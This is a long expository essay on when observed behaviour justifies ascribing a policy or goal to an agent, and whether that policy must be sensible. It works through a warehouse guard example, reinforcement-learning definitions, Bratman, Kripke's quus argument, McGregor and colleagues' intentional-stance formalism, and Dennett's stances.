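# When behaviour supports ascribing a policy or goal to an agent, and whether the policy must be sensible

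## What it means to ascribe a policy to an agent

To ascribe a policy or goal to an agent is to claim, based on what it does, that it follows a certain rule or pursues a certain end. People make such claims about colleagues, governments, cats and chess programs. Philosophers of mind and action ask what could justify these claims, and artificial intelligence researchers face the same problem when they try to infer a system's goals from its behaviour. Every ascription goes beyond its evidence, because a policy is general and the observed acts are few and particular. There is also a dispute about whether the ascribed policy has to make sense, or whether an agent can have a thoroughly foolish one.

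Suppose a night guard works at a warehouse whose two outer doors face north and south. The alarm has sounded twelve times since he took the job, and each time a camera has recorded him walking to the north door and locking it. His supervisor watches the recordings and concludes that he has a policy of locking the north door when the alarm sounds. What does she claim beyond what the camera recorded?

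### Behaviour, policy and goal

The guard's behaviour is what observers see him do and the circumstances in which he does it. Here, that means twelve lockings, with the hour and alarm for each. A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does, or how likely it is to take each action, in every circumstance it might meet, including those nobody has observed. A goal is what the behaviour aims at, and formal work represents it as a utility or reward function that ranks outcomes. The guard could pursue the goal of keeping thieves out by other policies, such as telephoning the police. He could also lock the north door at every alarm with a different goal, such as pleasing his supervisor.

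The exact definition comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how a system can learn to act from rewards. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, defines a policy $\pi$ as a function from histories to probability distributions over actions:

$$\pi(a \mid h) = P(A_t = a \mid H_t = h)$$

Here $h$ is the history, meaning everything the agent has observed, done and received as reward so far, and $\pi(a \mid h)$ is the probability that its next action is $a$. If the guard's policy is to lock the north door at every alarm, that action has probability 1 after every history that ends with an alarm, including those in which the building is on fire or two alarms sound at once.

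Under this definition, the supervisor has less evidence than it first seemed. No two of the twelve alarms had the same history, because each alarm's history included the alarms before it. She therefore has one observation for each of twelve histories and none for the rest. To treat the twelve as repeated trials, she must assume that the guard responds only to the current alarm and ignores what went before. The histories she observes also depend on the guard's environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) represents an environment as a second function, from histories and actions to what the agent perceives next. The policy and the environment together determine how likely each history is, so if the building never has a fire, she cannot observe what the guard does in one.

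The definition does not require a policy to be good. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), which uses a simpler version with the agent's present state in place of its history, states that any such mapping counts as a policy, optimal or not. A policy can be judged good or bad only relative to a goal. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) defines an optimal policy in the usual way, as one that maximises the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards discounted. Under the formal definition, the guard certainly has some policy, and so does a door with an electric bolt wired to the alarm.

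### Policies as intentions

In ordinary speech, "policy" means something more. For the philosopher Michael Bratman, a policy is something the agent has adopted. *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (Bratman 2005) describes a diner who values both a pleasant dinner and productive work afterwards. A second glass of wine would spoil the work, so she ranks a pattern of one-glass dinners above a pattern of two-glass dinners. Halfway through the meal, she briefly ranks a second glass higher, just this once. Because she knows this will happen often, she commits herself in advance to one glass. Her policy is "a general intention, a personal rule". Hitchcock (2002) similarly treats policies as more general than plans. On Hitchcock's account, to have a policy is to carry out a certain type of plan whenever certain conditions hold.

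Two features of intentions make such a policy a standing one, which the agent holds to over time. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman points out that an intention normally controls what a person does once she sees that the time to act has come, and that she is normally disposed not to reconsider it. Reconsidering takes time and can upset other plans she has built around the intention. It can therefore be reasonable for her to act on an intention that she would reasonably have dropped had she reconsidered, as long as the improvement would have been too small to justify reconsidering.

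The diner is a harder case, because she does reconsider, and at that moment she prefers the second glass. If rationality means acting on one's present ranking of the options, following her policy seems irrational. Bratman replies that the policy, unlike her momentary preference, organises her thought and action over time, so it better represents where she stands. He adds that she knows she would regret the second glass and be glad to have refused it. Without that expected regret, he concedes, a firm present preference would normally override the policy, and sticking to the policy would be a kind of policy worship.

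A standing policy is easiest to detect when it conflicts with what the agent would prefer at the moment. If a guard leaves his supper to lock the door on a freezing night, that is better evidence of a policy than his locking it on several mild nights when he was already on his feet.

Ascribing a policy to the guard also rules out the possibility that he decided afresh at each of the twelve alarms and reached the same decision every time. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, argues that governing oneself over time takes more than a series of separately self-governed choices; the choices have to connect, with later plans building on earlier ones. In his example, taken from Sartre, a young man resolves to stay with his mother and later resolves to join the Free French. Each decision expresses something he values, but the second doesn't build on the first. The decisions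 of a guard who decides afresh each time are also unconnected, although on the recordings they look the same as a policy.

### Habit

Habit could also produce the same twelve recordings. Owens (2017), in *Habitual agency*, defines a policy much as Bratman does, as an intention to do or refrain from a type of action in certain circumstances, and distinguishes it from a habit by how it originates. Someone who adopts a policy of running every lunchtime does so for reasons that favour the whole pattern, such as health. Someone with a habit of walking every morning may have gone on Monday for the sunshine and on Wednesday to escape a family row, and formed the habit by Friday without any single reason for it.

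The habits Owens has in mind grow out of repeated choices, and unlike reflexes, they can be acted on deliberately. His example is a man who arrives at a beach where nearly everyone is naked, thinks "I don't go naked in public", and keeps his trunks on without weighing the merits. A policy can also block deliberation, but only within a certain range of circumstances. The lunchtime runner should reconsider whether to run because of a tropical storm, but not because of a summer shower.

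A policy differs from a habit when the agent's reasons no longer apply. Suppose the runner started running to add five years to his life and then learns that it is more likely to give him a seizure. According to Owens, if he refuses to reconsider, his policy no longer makes his running intelligible; it works more like a hypnotic suggestion. The walker, by contrast, can still intelligibly act out of habit when he knows that none of his earlier reasons applies today.

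The supervisor could use this as a test. If the guard locks the north door because he thinks thieves come that way, she can show him that they do not and see what he does at the thirteenth alarm. The result would be evidence but not proof, since Owens is describing when an action makes sense, and people sometimes persist with policies they know have lost their point. Habit is also open to criticism on Owens's account, because a man who came to think the habit itself worthless could not go on acting from it in the same intelligible way.

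### From fitting a rule to following it

The supervisor's sentence "he has a policy of locking the north door" can therefore carry claims of quite different strength.

The weakest claim is that his past acts fit the rule. The recordings establish this, provided the camera missed no alarm, but it implies nothing about what he will do tomorrow.

A stronger claim is that he would also lock the door in cases nobody has observed, both future alarms and alarms that will never sound. More recordings help, but their variety matters more than their number. Twelve alarms at three in the morning with the guard in his usual chair don't show what he would do at noon, or from the far side of the building. The supervisor can test such cases by sounding an alarm under conditions she chooses. A perfect record can also occur by chance. A guard who locks the door only nine times in ten, independently each time,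 has about a 28 per cent chance of locking it at all twelve alarms.

The strongest claim is that the rule guides him. An agent conforms to a policy if its acts match it, and follows the policy if the policy guides those acts. Suppose that at every alarm the guard steps out of the north door for a cigarette and locks up when he comes back. He conforms perfectly and would do so at the next hundred alarms, but he is following a rule about cigarettes. The electric bolt conforms even more reliably. Owens borrows a parallel distinction about reasons from the philosopher Joseph Raz. A person who habitually takes a wise parent's advice acts as the parent's reasons recommend, and does so not by accident, but doesn't know what those reasons are.

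To show that a rule guides the guard, the evidence has to show that his acts depend on it. It would help to know whether he looks for a chain if the lock jams, and whether he turns back and treats the lapse as a mistake if he walks past the door while distracted. It would also help to know whether he stops when the supervisor withdraws the instruction but carries on when he runs out of cigarettes. His own account of what he is doing counts as well, although people can be wrong about why they act. Twelve recordings of a door closing without trouble contain none of this evidence.

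### Whether there is a policy, and which

An observer can doubt whether an agent has any standing policy or goal, or be sure that it has one but unsure which. Either doubt can arise without the other. An engineer can state exactly how the electric bolt responds to an alarm and still see no use in crediting it with a goal. The guard's supervisor, by contrast, may be sure that he is acting on purpose but unable to tell whether his rule is about the north door or the door nearest his chair.

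*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) formalises the contrast. It describes a "device" directly by its mapping from inputs to outputs and an "agent" by the function it optimises, then applies Bayes' rule to a system's behaviour to calculate the probability that the system is one or the other. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) likewise distinguishes explaining a system by its internal state from explaining it by a combination of norms and beliefs. Both works start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

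When an ascribed policy looks pointless, people often confuse doubt about whether the agent has a policy with doubt about which policy it has. A supervisor who thinks that locking the north door achieves nothing might conclude that the guard is acting on reflex and has no policy. She might instead conclude that he has a different policy from the one she first supposed. An argument for one conclusion need not support the other.

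### What "sensible" can mean

If every thief who has broken into the warehouse came through the south door, and the guard does not know this, is his policy sensible?

The policy is coherent with the agent's aims and beliefs, since he wants to keep thieves out and thinks they would come from the north, so he locks the north door. It is not effective, because it has never stopped anyone. Its aim is worthwhile if the goods in the warehouse deserve protection.

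Other guards combine these qualities differently. One works with the thieves and locks the north door to delay the police while his friends use the south door. His policy is coherent and effective, but its aim is bad. Another has read every break-in report and wants only to keep thieves out, yet he keeps locking the north door while the south door stands open. His aim is good, but his policy doesn't serve it, either in fact or given what he believes.

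Bratman's notion of instrumental rationality covers only this kind of coherence, since it is relative to what the agent currently values, intends and cares about. Objecting that those attitudes miss important goods is a different criticism. In *Structural Rationality*, Kiesewetter and Worsnip draw a related distinction between structural rationality, which is coherence among a person's attitudes, and substantive rationality, which is responding to reasons. They discuss John Broome's case of Lois, who has a piece of fish in front of her and no way of knowing that it contains salmonella. She has a decisive reason not to eat it, yet she is not irrational if she does. Some philosophers infer that rationality is only coherence. Others answer that it does require responding to reasons, but only to those that a person's evidence makes available. On that second view, the guard's ignorance excuses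 him if nobody told him about the south door, but may not if the reports have been lying unread on his desk.

A policy is sensible if there is good reason to have it, but a claim that it is sensible must specify from whose point of view. The guard's policy is sensible from his own point of view, but not from that of a supervisor who has read the reports.

### Followable policies, and the question

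An agent may be unable to use an excellent policy. "At each alarm, lock the door that the thieves are about to try" would protect the warehouse better than anything the guard now does, but he cannot tell which door that is. We can call a policy followable if the agent can work out its verdict in each case and then act on it without being irrational. We borrow the term from ethics. *Rational Moral Ignorance*, an essay on what a person should do if she blamelessly believes a false moral theory, uses "followable" alongside "action-guiding" to describe moral requirements. One attraction of letting such a person act on her rational moral beliefs is that moral requirements then seem followable, though according to the essay this thought is hard to justify.

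Both halves of the definition matter. Suppose the guard has time to reach only one door. The policy "Lock the south door at each alarm" would be effective, and he can work out at once what it requires. But while he believes that thieves come from the north, acting on it would mean leaving open the door he expects them to use, which goes against his own aim. The policy becomes followable for him once somebody shows him the reports. "Lock the north door at each alarm" is already followable for him, although it is useless.

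Given a record of what an agent has done, what justifies an observer in claiming that the agent would follow a certain policy in unobserved cases, or that the policy guides the agent? Must the policy be sensible for the claim to be justified? "Sensible" could mean that the policy is coherent by the agent's own standards, that it is actually effective, or that it aims at something the observer also thinks worth having.

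## Why any record of behaviour fits many policies and many goals

The twelve recordings of the guard fit the policy of locking the north door at every alarm, but they also fit policies under which he does something else at the thirteenth. Even if the supervisor learned what he would do in every possible situation, she still would not know what he was trying to achieve, because one complete policy can serve many different goals.

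### Plus and quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke set out a sceptical argument that he found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. It concerns someone who has done many sums but has never added a number as large as 57. The figure itself is unimportant because, as Jackman notes in *Answering Kripke’s Skeptic*, there must be some number she has never reached. Somebody now asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic replies that, given what she has always meant by "plus", she should have answered 5. Perhaps, he suggests, she has always meant "quus", a function that works like this:

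$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Every answer she has ever given is correct for both plus and quus. The sceptic admits that his suggestion is wild and surely false, but asks her to name the fact that makes it false.

The sceptic accepts that 68 and 57 add up to 125 and that the speaker remembers her past perfectly. He asks which function her plus sign stood for. She cannot answer that she once told herself to say 125 in this case, because she had never considered it. In a passage reproduced in Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, Kripke says that she gave herself only a finite number of examples. She may cite facts of any kind, including facts about her private thoughts. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein*, whatever she cites must both make it the case that she meant plus and show that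 125 is therefore the answer she ought to give.

She might say that she learned a method. To add two numbers, she counts out two heaps of marbles, pushes them together and counts the result. The sceptic then asks how she knows that by "count" she meant count rather than "quount", which matches counting for small heaps but differs from it for large ones. The sceptic can ask the same question about any further rule she offers to explain "count".

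Kripke's sceptic concludes that no fact settles what a speaker meant, and so it isn't true that she meant addition. A supervisor watching a guard can reject that conclusion and still have a problem, because a finite list of past cases fits more than one rule, as the definition of quus shows.

### A quus for the guard

The matching policy for the guard is "Lock the north door at the first twelve alarms and the south door at every alarm after that". It fits all the recordings, but it is gerrymandered, meaning that somebody tailored it to the record by placing the cut-off exactly where the recordings end.

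Many other policies also fit the twelve recordings. Suppose that at each alarm the guard locks either the north door or the south door, and that his choice can depend only on the alarm's number. Then $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ deterministic policies for the next ten alarms agree with the recordings. If he locks the north door at the thirteenth alarm, that rules out half of them. But the supervisor will then want to know about the twenty-third alarm, and including it brings the number back to 1,024. More evidence rules out particular policies without reducing the number that remain for the next ten alarms.

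A written instruction would help her but would not remove the problem entirely. Verheggen points out in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40* that Kripke's problem applies to all linguistic expressions. If the guard's duty card reads "At each alarm, lock the north door", a determined sceptic can still ask what the guard takes "alarm" to cover.

### What the agent would do

One reply is that what somebody means by "plus" depends on her dispositions, or how she would answer if asked, rather than on the record of her answers. A glass can be fragile without ever breaking, because it would shatter if struck. Similarly, on this view, she meant plus because it was true even before anyone asked her for 68 + 57 that she would answer 125. The guard would lock the north door at the thirteenth alarm, so he doesn't have the gerrymandered policy.

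The reply does exclude quus and the guard's twelve-alarm policy, but Kripke answers, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to add them. Her dispositions therefore also fit "skaddition", which gives the sum for all numbers small enough for her to handle and 5 for the rest. A defender can say that she would give the right sum if she had a large enough brain and a long enough life. Kripke replies that nobody knows what a person altered so drastically would do; she might go mad, or start answering by a rule like quus. The defender could instead stipulate that the altered person would carry out her intentions about "+", but this assumes we already know what those intentions are, which is the question at issue.

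For most purposes, the supervisor can ignore Kripke's objection that dispositions are finite, because she needs to know the guard's policy only for alarms that could occur within a human lifetime. His other objection, that people are also disposed to make mistakes, should worry her more.

Suppose someone answers 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6 and 12 to 6 + 7, and would always do so. We want to say that she means addition and gets it wrong. But if she means whatever function fits her answers, she means some other function and is always right. Similarly, suppose the guard stumbles to the south door and locks it whenever an alarm wakes him from deep sleep. He may have a policy of locking the north door and sometimes fail to carry it out, or he may have a policy of locking the south door when woken from deep sleep. A complete list of what he would do is the same in both cases, so the supervisor must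 already have decided what his policy is to call locking the south door a mistake.

The answer depends on which sense of "policy" she means. In the formal sense, the guard's policy includes the stumbling, and a full account of his dispositions settles it for every case they cover. In the sense of a standing intention, he can fall short of his policy. Kripke thought this was the main trouble with dispositions, because they describe what a person will do, while a meaning or an intention determines what would count as doing it correctly. Some philosophers, including Jackman, still defend versions of the dispositional reply. But an observer who knows what the guard would do can rule out a gerrymandered policy and still be unable to tell his policy from his lapses.

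### The simplest policy

Most people would dismiss the twelve-alarm policy on the grounds that it is needlessly complicated. Scientists do the same when they fit curves. Harman (1988), in *The Simplest Hypothesis*, gives four observations of a quantity Y that depends on X: when X is 1, 3, 4 and 9, Y is 2, 6, 8 and 18. Anyone would guess that Y = 2X, and so that Y is 4 when X is 2. But the following formula also fits all four observations:

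$$Y = 2X + (X-1)(X-3)(X-4)(X-9)$$

The added product is zero only at the observed values of X. When X is 2, it equals −14, so the formula gives Y = −10. By multiplying the product by a different constant, we can make Y take any value at X = 2 and still fit the observations.

Since the data cannot favour one of these formulas, the preference has to come from somewhere else, and Bayes' rule shows where. Let N be the hypothesis that the guard always locks the north door, G the twelve-alarm policy and D the twelve recordings. Both hypotheses predict D with certainty, so

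$$\frac{P(N \mid D)}{P(G \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid N)}{P(D \mid G)} \cdot \frac{P(N)}{P(G)} = \frac{P(N)}{P(G)}$$

The recordings don't change the supervisor's odds between N and G. If she thought N was a million times more likely than G before she saw them, she still does. That belief is reasonable, but the recordings gave her no evidence for it.

Simplicity also depends on vocabulary. Suppose "the norther door" means the north door for the first twelve alarms and the south door afterwards, and "the souther door" means the reverse. The gerrymandered policy is then simply "Lock the norther door", while the ordinary policy becomes "Lock the norther door at the first twelve alarms and the souther door after that". Nelson Goodman made this point with the colour word "grue", which applies to green things until some date and to blue things afterwards.

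The supervisor can answer the word game by pointing to a difference in the guard rather than in the language. To follow the gerrymandered policy, he would have to count the alarms, or something in him would have to register the thirteenth as different, whereas he needs no count to follow the ordinary policy. She can look for signs of counting, such as marks on a calendar or knowledge of how many alarms there have been. Used this way, simplicity is shorthand for a claim about what is likely to be going on inside him.

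Simplicity can still mislead her, because people hold policies with odd exceptions and dates. The guard's contract might require him to lock the south door from April, when the builders finish a new loading bay, and April might happen to begin after the twelfth alarm. The hypothesis with the cut-off would then be true and the simplest one false. A cut-off is suspicious when nothing supports it except the place where the record stops. Simplicity also doesn't answer Kripke's sceptic, who denies that there is any fact for the hypotheses to be right or wrong about, and a rule for choosing between hypotheses cannot supply one.

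### A whole policy, and still no goal

Suppose the supervisor overcame all these difficulties and knew the guard's policy completely. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) start from such complete knowledge of a system's policy and ask which goals and beliefs an observer could then ascribe to the system. Their framework has one part for the system and another for what the observer ascribes to it.

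They represent the system as a "transducer", which is a policy in the formal sense, set out one step at a time. After the system acts and receives a sensor input, the transducer is replaced by a new one that gives the probabilities for the next action. A transducer does not describe the system's internal mechanism.

The ascription is a "teleo-environment", a second transducer that takes in the system's actions and returns sensor readings. At each step it also returns a signal, either "success" or "nothing", which the system never sees. The system's ascribed goal is to make success happen at least once, and later successes make no difference. The teleo-environment describes the world as the system supposedly believes it to be and what the system supposedly wants to happen there, so it need not resemble the real surroundings.

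For a policy $\pi$ and a teleo-environment $\varepsilon$, let $S(\pi, \varepsilon)$ be the probability that success occurs at least once. The policy is optimal for $\varepsilon$ if no other policy $\pi'$ does better:

$$S(\pi', \varepsilon) \le S(\pi, \varepsilon) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi'$$

When this holds, the observer may ascribe $\varepsilon$ to the system. The system behaves just as a perfectly rational agent with those beliefs and that goal would, so the ascription is consistent.

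Locking the north door is optimal for the guard in a teleo-environment where thieves gather outside it whenever the alarm sounds and success means that no thief gets in during the night. An observer can therefore ascribe to him the belief that thieves gather there and the goal of keeping them out. She cannot combine that goal with the belief that thieves come only through the south door, because a rational guard who believed this would lock the south door instead.

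### Every system passes

The framework rules out particular ascriptions, but never all of them. McGregor and colleagues define a "doom" environment in which success never occurs, whatever the system does. Every policy then has zero probability of success, so none does better than another and all are optimal. An observer can therefore describe anything, including a guard who picks doors by tossing a coin, as wanting something it believes to be impossible and acting accordingly.

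This ascription is useless because it fits every policy equally. An observer might instead look for a teleo-environment in which the system's policy is the only optimal one, since that would determine exactly what the system does. McGregor and colleagues prove that such a teleo-environment exists if and only if the policy is deterministic.

A random policy is never the only best policy, because it is a mixture of predictable ones. Suppose a guard tosses a coin at the first alarm, locks the north door on heads and the south door on tails, and otherwise behaves predictably. His chance of success is the average of the chances he would have by always locking the north door at that alarm and by always locking the south door. An average cannot exceed both of the numbers that go into it, so at least one of the two predictable policies must do at least as well as the coin.

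For deterministic policies, McGregor and colleagues construct a suitable teleo-environment. As long as the system follows its policy, each step brings a three-in-four chance of success. The first time it deviates, it enters the doom environment, where it can never succeed. The sensor readings arrive at random, so every situation has some chance of coming up and the test covers the whole policy.

Take the policy of locking the north door at every alarm, and let each alarm be one step. A guard who keeps to it has a one-in-four chance of missing success at each alarm. The chance that he misses at all of the first $n$ alarms is $(1/4)^n$, which shrinks towards zero, so he is certain to succeed eventually. Compare a guard who locks the north door twelve times and then, at the thirteenth alarm, locks the south door. He has had thirteen chances, because in this model the outcome of a step arrives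 together with the action, and he will get no more. His probability of success is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{13} = 1 - \frac{1}{67{,}108{,}864}$$

This is extremely close to 1 but still below it, which is enough for the proof. Any other departure, however late or rare, also leaves some chance of failure. Any probability strictly between zero and one would work in place of three in four. If it were one, success would come at the first step and later behaviour would make no difference. If it were zero, no behaviour would make a difference.

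Under this ascription, the guard wants something to happen, never learns whether it has, and believes he will lose any chance of it the first time he fails to lock the north door. The same construction works whichever policy we start with. It can produce a guard who believes he must lock the north door exactly twelve times and the south door ever after. It also works for the electric bolt, which responds to the alarm in a fixed way and is therefore uniquely optimal for a teleo-environment of its own.

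The equivalence with determinism can fail when there are limits on what the system could have done instead. McGregor and colleagues adapt a puzzle about an absent-minded driver who wants to turn off at the second exit of a motorway but cannot remember whether he has passed any. If he always continues, he never gets there, and if he always turns, he leaves at the first exit. If he continues with probability $p$, his chance of success is $p(1-p)$, which peaks at one quarter when $p$ is a half. Tossing a fair coin is therefore the unique best policy for a driver with no memory. An observer who knows about the driver's poor memory can make sense of this behaviour, even though it would never be uniquely optimal for someone with a better memory.

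### Some utility function or other

We learn nothing about an agent by finding a utility function it maximises, unless we restrict which functions are allowed. Some people infer otherwise because rational agents are often described as maximising a utility function. But suppose a function assigns 1 to every history in which the guard locks the north door at each alarm, and 0 to all others. Both the guard and the bolt maximise this function.

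Even behaviour that looks incoherent can fit a goal. Suppose the guard pays a coin to swap the north chair for the east chair, another to swap east for south, and a third to swap south for north, and then starts again. No ranking of the three chairs fits these swaps, but a utility function over whole histories can fit them by assigning the highest value to the history in which the guard keeps paying to repeat the cycle.

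The theorems that economists and decision theorists use to justify talk of utility start from more information than an observer of behaviour has. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern began with an agent's ranking of gambles and showed that a ranking with certain formal properties is equivalent to ranking by expected value. Their result has content because rankings can lack those properties, but an observer of behaviour has no such ranking to start from. McGregor and colleagues explain in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that the classical theorems also determine the representation up to fairly simple transformations, while the teleo-environments that specify one policy can be of very different kinds.

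Saying that the guard maximises some utility function is informative only if the observer limits what the function may depend on. For example, the observer could say that he acts to maximise the number of nights on which nothing is stolen. This is informative because the guard's behaviour could easily fail to fit it.

### Beliefs and goals trade off

The difficulty remains even if observers set aside artificial ascriptions and consider only goals that people actually have. The guard may lock the north door because he wants to keep thieves out and believes they are outside it. He may also lock it because he believes the thieves are already in the building and will leave by that door, and he wants to trap them until the police arrive. Both goals are ordinary and both beliefs are plausible, yet the behaviour is the same.

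An expected-value calculation illustrates the trade-off. Let $p$ be the probability the guard gives to locking the door stopping a thief, $v$ the value he places on stopping one, and $c$ how much he dislikes getting up. He locks the door when $pv > c$. Suppose $c = 1$. A guard who thinks thieves quite likely ($p = 0.5$) and cares moderately ($v = 4$) gets an expected value of 2 from locking, and so does a guard who thinks them very unlikely ($p = 0.02$) and cares enormously ($v = 100$). Both lock the door, because the decision depends on $p$ and $v$ only through their product.

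An observer can infer an agent's preferences from its choices only by knowing its beliefs, and vice versa. For this reason, McGregor and colleagues don't treat preferences as observable in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. A teleo-environment instead combines beliefs and preferences, so changing the ascribed goal also means changing the ascribed world. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, usually avoids part of this problem by assuming the environment is known, but the same behaviour can still fit different goals if the agent's assumed skill in pursuing them also changes.

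The supervisor can try to find out which goal the guard has. She tells him over the radio that the building is empty and then sounds the alarm. If he wants to keep thieves out, he should still lock the door, but if he wants to trap them inside, he has no reason to. Suppose he locks it. This counts against the trapping goal only if he believed her, because a guard who thought she was mistaken would also lock the door to trap the thieves. She can infer something about his goal because she assumes that people generally believe what their supervisors tell them over the radio. That is a sensible assumption about his beliefs, but she did not establish it by seeing him lock the door.

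An agent's goal can also make its behaviour misleading evidence of its beliefs. Suppose a guard wants to catch at least one thief and will never learn whether he has. He sets a trap that works nine times in ten. If it worked, a second thief will come to the north door. If it failed, the first thief will try the south door. The guard can cover only one door, and he chooses the south because a second capture adds nothing to his goal. An observer who assumed that he goes where he expects a thief would conclude that he thinks the trap failed, when he may be 90 per cent sure that it worked.

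This case is modelled on an example from McGregor and colleagues, and it illustrates a theorem about how ascriptions change over time. If an ascription is permissible at one step, an updated version is permissible at the next, but the update must be made as if the agent had learned that success has not yet happened. They call this "value-laden filtering". They also show that the observer can always choose a different ascription, in which success can occur only once, and update it in the ordinary way. The guard's behaviour therefore fits both an ascription on which he is certain that the trap failed and one on which he thinks that it probably worked and that nothing he does now would matter if it did.

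### Why fit is too weak a test

McGregor and colleagues describe their result as, in a sense, a "no-go theorem". The only feature shared by all systems that are uniquely optimal for some goal is determinism. Many door bolts are also deterministic, so this feature does not let an observer tell agents from other things by their behaviour. The theorem therefore challenges statistical tests such as the one in *Agents and Devices*, although those tests rely on prior assumptions about which goals and mechanisms are likely, as well as on fit.

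Behaviour is still evidence about goals, and some ascriptions are better than others. The theorem says that some ascription always fits the behaviour, but any given one may fail. If the guard ignores the north door at the next alarm, that refutes several ascriptions the supervisor might have believed. The theorem also does not show that the guard and the bolt are alike inside. The framework deals only with behaving as if one had beliefs and goals, and leaves open whether really having them requires anything more. It also cannot distinguish beliefs that have the same practical effects. In the paper's example, a person can believe that a jar holds seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49.

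*Formalising the intentional stance 1* acknowledges that the framework has no way to rank one permissible ascription above another. McGregor and colleagues doubt that it will often, if ever, be fruitful to explain a real agent's behaviour by ascribing to it the belief that it must act exactly as it does. They suspect that a ranking will have to account for agents' limited memory and reasoning, which they have only begun to study.

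The supervisor's case shows the problem with that belief. She can't write down the teleo-environment in which any departure from the guard's policy forfeits success unless she already knows the policy. If she knows only the twelve recordings, she can construct one version in which he must lock the north door at the thirteenth alarm and another in which he must not, and neither helps her predict what he will do. But she can arrive at "He wants to keep thieves out, and he thinks they come from the north" from the twelve recordings, and use it to work out what he would do if the lock jammed or if he heard glass breaking on the south side.

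## The intentional stance: prediction as the justification

Dennett (1981) argues in *True Believers* that a system really has beliefs and desires if observers can reliably predict its behaviour by ascribing them to it. On this view, successful prediction is the whole test, so observers don't first need to find the beliefs and desires inside the system.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

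Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, asks how an opponent might predict the next move of a chess-playing computer. One way is the physical stance, which predicts from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. The opponent would trace the effects of his own move through the circuits until the machine printed its reply. This would work in principle, but there are far too many variables to track. People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that the machine will do nothing because it isn't plugged in.

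From the design stance, the opponent ignores the materials and assumes that the machine works as its makers intended. If he knows the program, he can follow its instructions to work out its move. Most people predict an alarm clock's behaviour this way, without knowing whether it contains a spring or a battery. But the design stance covers only designed behaviour. To predict what the clock will do when somebody fills it with liquid helium, we need physics.

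By 1971, the best chess programs were too complicated for even their designers to predict from the design stance. An opponent did better to take the intentional stance and ask which move would be best for a player who wanted to win and could see the board. This stance assumes that the machine works as designed and that the design is good, so a weakness in the program can make the prediction fail. The prediction also depends on what information the opponent ascribes to the machine. For example, the machine's best move may be different if its information includes the fact that the opponent cannot see four moves ahead.

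The intentional stance often leaves several moves open, but it rules out most legal moves. Dennett estimates that in a typical position, perhaps half a dozen of the many available have any merit.

### The procedure

To use the intentional stance, an observer first decides to treat the system as a rational agent. She then works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. Finally, she predicts that it will do whatever would best serve those desires if those beliefs were true.

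Dennett gives more specific rules for the middle steps. The observer should assume that the system believes all the truths relevant to its interests that its experience has made available. The supervisor can assume that the guard knows where both doors are, but not that he knows how many bricks are in the wall, although he has had plenty of time to count them. If she ascribes a false belief to him, she needs to explain how he acquired it, and the explanation will consist mostly of true beliefs. For example, he may think that thieves come from the north because his predecessor told him so, and he rightly believes that his predecessor worked there for years.

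She first attributes basic desires to the guard, such as survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, then adds desires for whatever he thinks will help satisfy them. A bizarre or harmful desire needs a special explanation, just as a false belief does. She starts by assuming he is perfectly rational and lowers that estimate as his behaviour requires.

These rules are meant to deal with the trade-off between beliefs and goals. A man's standing under a tree shows that he thinks it is raining, but only if he wants to stay dry. As Dennett points out, asking him helps only if he wants to tell the truth. An observer avoids the problem by assuming that people generally have the beliefs and desires they ought to have in their circumstances.

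The assumption needs support, which natural selection provides for living things. Suppose travellers reach another planet and find creatures quite unlike any on Earth. If the creatures have evolved, they probably respond to common events in ways that help them survive and reproduce. The travellers can find out what is dangerous or nourishing for bodies like theirs, ascribe to them desires to avoid danger and obtain food, and use those desires to predict their behaviour.

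### Lecterns and thermostats

Dennett rejects ascribing beliefs and desires to a lectern because doing so adds no predictive power. Suppose the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. We would predict that a rational agent with that belief and desire would keep still. The prediction is correct, but we already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and we chose the belief and desire to match.

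The same objection rules out ascribing to the guard the belief that he would lose all chance of success if he departed from his policy. It also applies to the electric bolt on the warehouse door, since "it locks when the alarm sounds" already predicts everything the bolt will do. An ascription is justified when it predicts reliably and no simpler description would predict as well.

A thermostat is a less clear case. People can predict its behaviour by supposing that it believes the room is cold and wants it warmer, but an engineer who understands the mechanism doesn't need to. It is also doubtful that the supposed belief is about heat, because little in the mechanism is specific to heat. With different inputs and outputs, the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train.

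Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. It can now see people shivering, work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold, and buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. It would be hard to make this device control a water tank, because it would respond to the change of surroundings, and its internal states would make sense only in a place with rooms, weather and fuel. We therefore have much better reason to ascribe beliefs about heat to it than to the simple thermostat. Dennett finds no point in these improvements at which real belief begins, although the distance between a thermostat and a person is enormous.

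### What the Martian misses

If we don't need to ascribe beliefs to a mechanism once we understand it, then a clever enough observer might not need to ascribe them to humans either. Dennett develops this objection, which he credits to the philosopher Robert Nozick, by imagining Martians who can predict everything on Earth from the motion of its particles. These Martians would find people as simple as engineers find thermostats.

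These Martians could predict the exact finger movements with which a stockbroker orders 500 shares in General Motors. Dennett argues that they would still miss a real pattern if they did not notice that countless other movements, by the stockbroker or someone else, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

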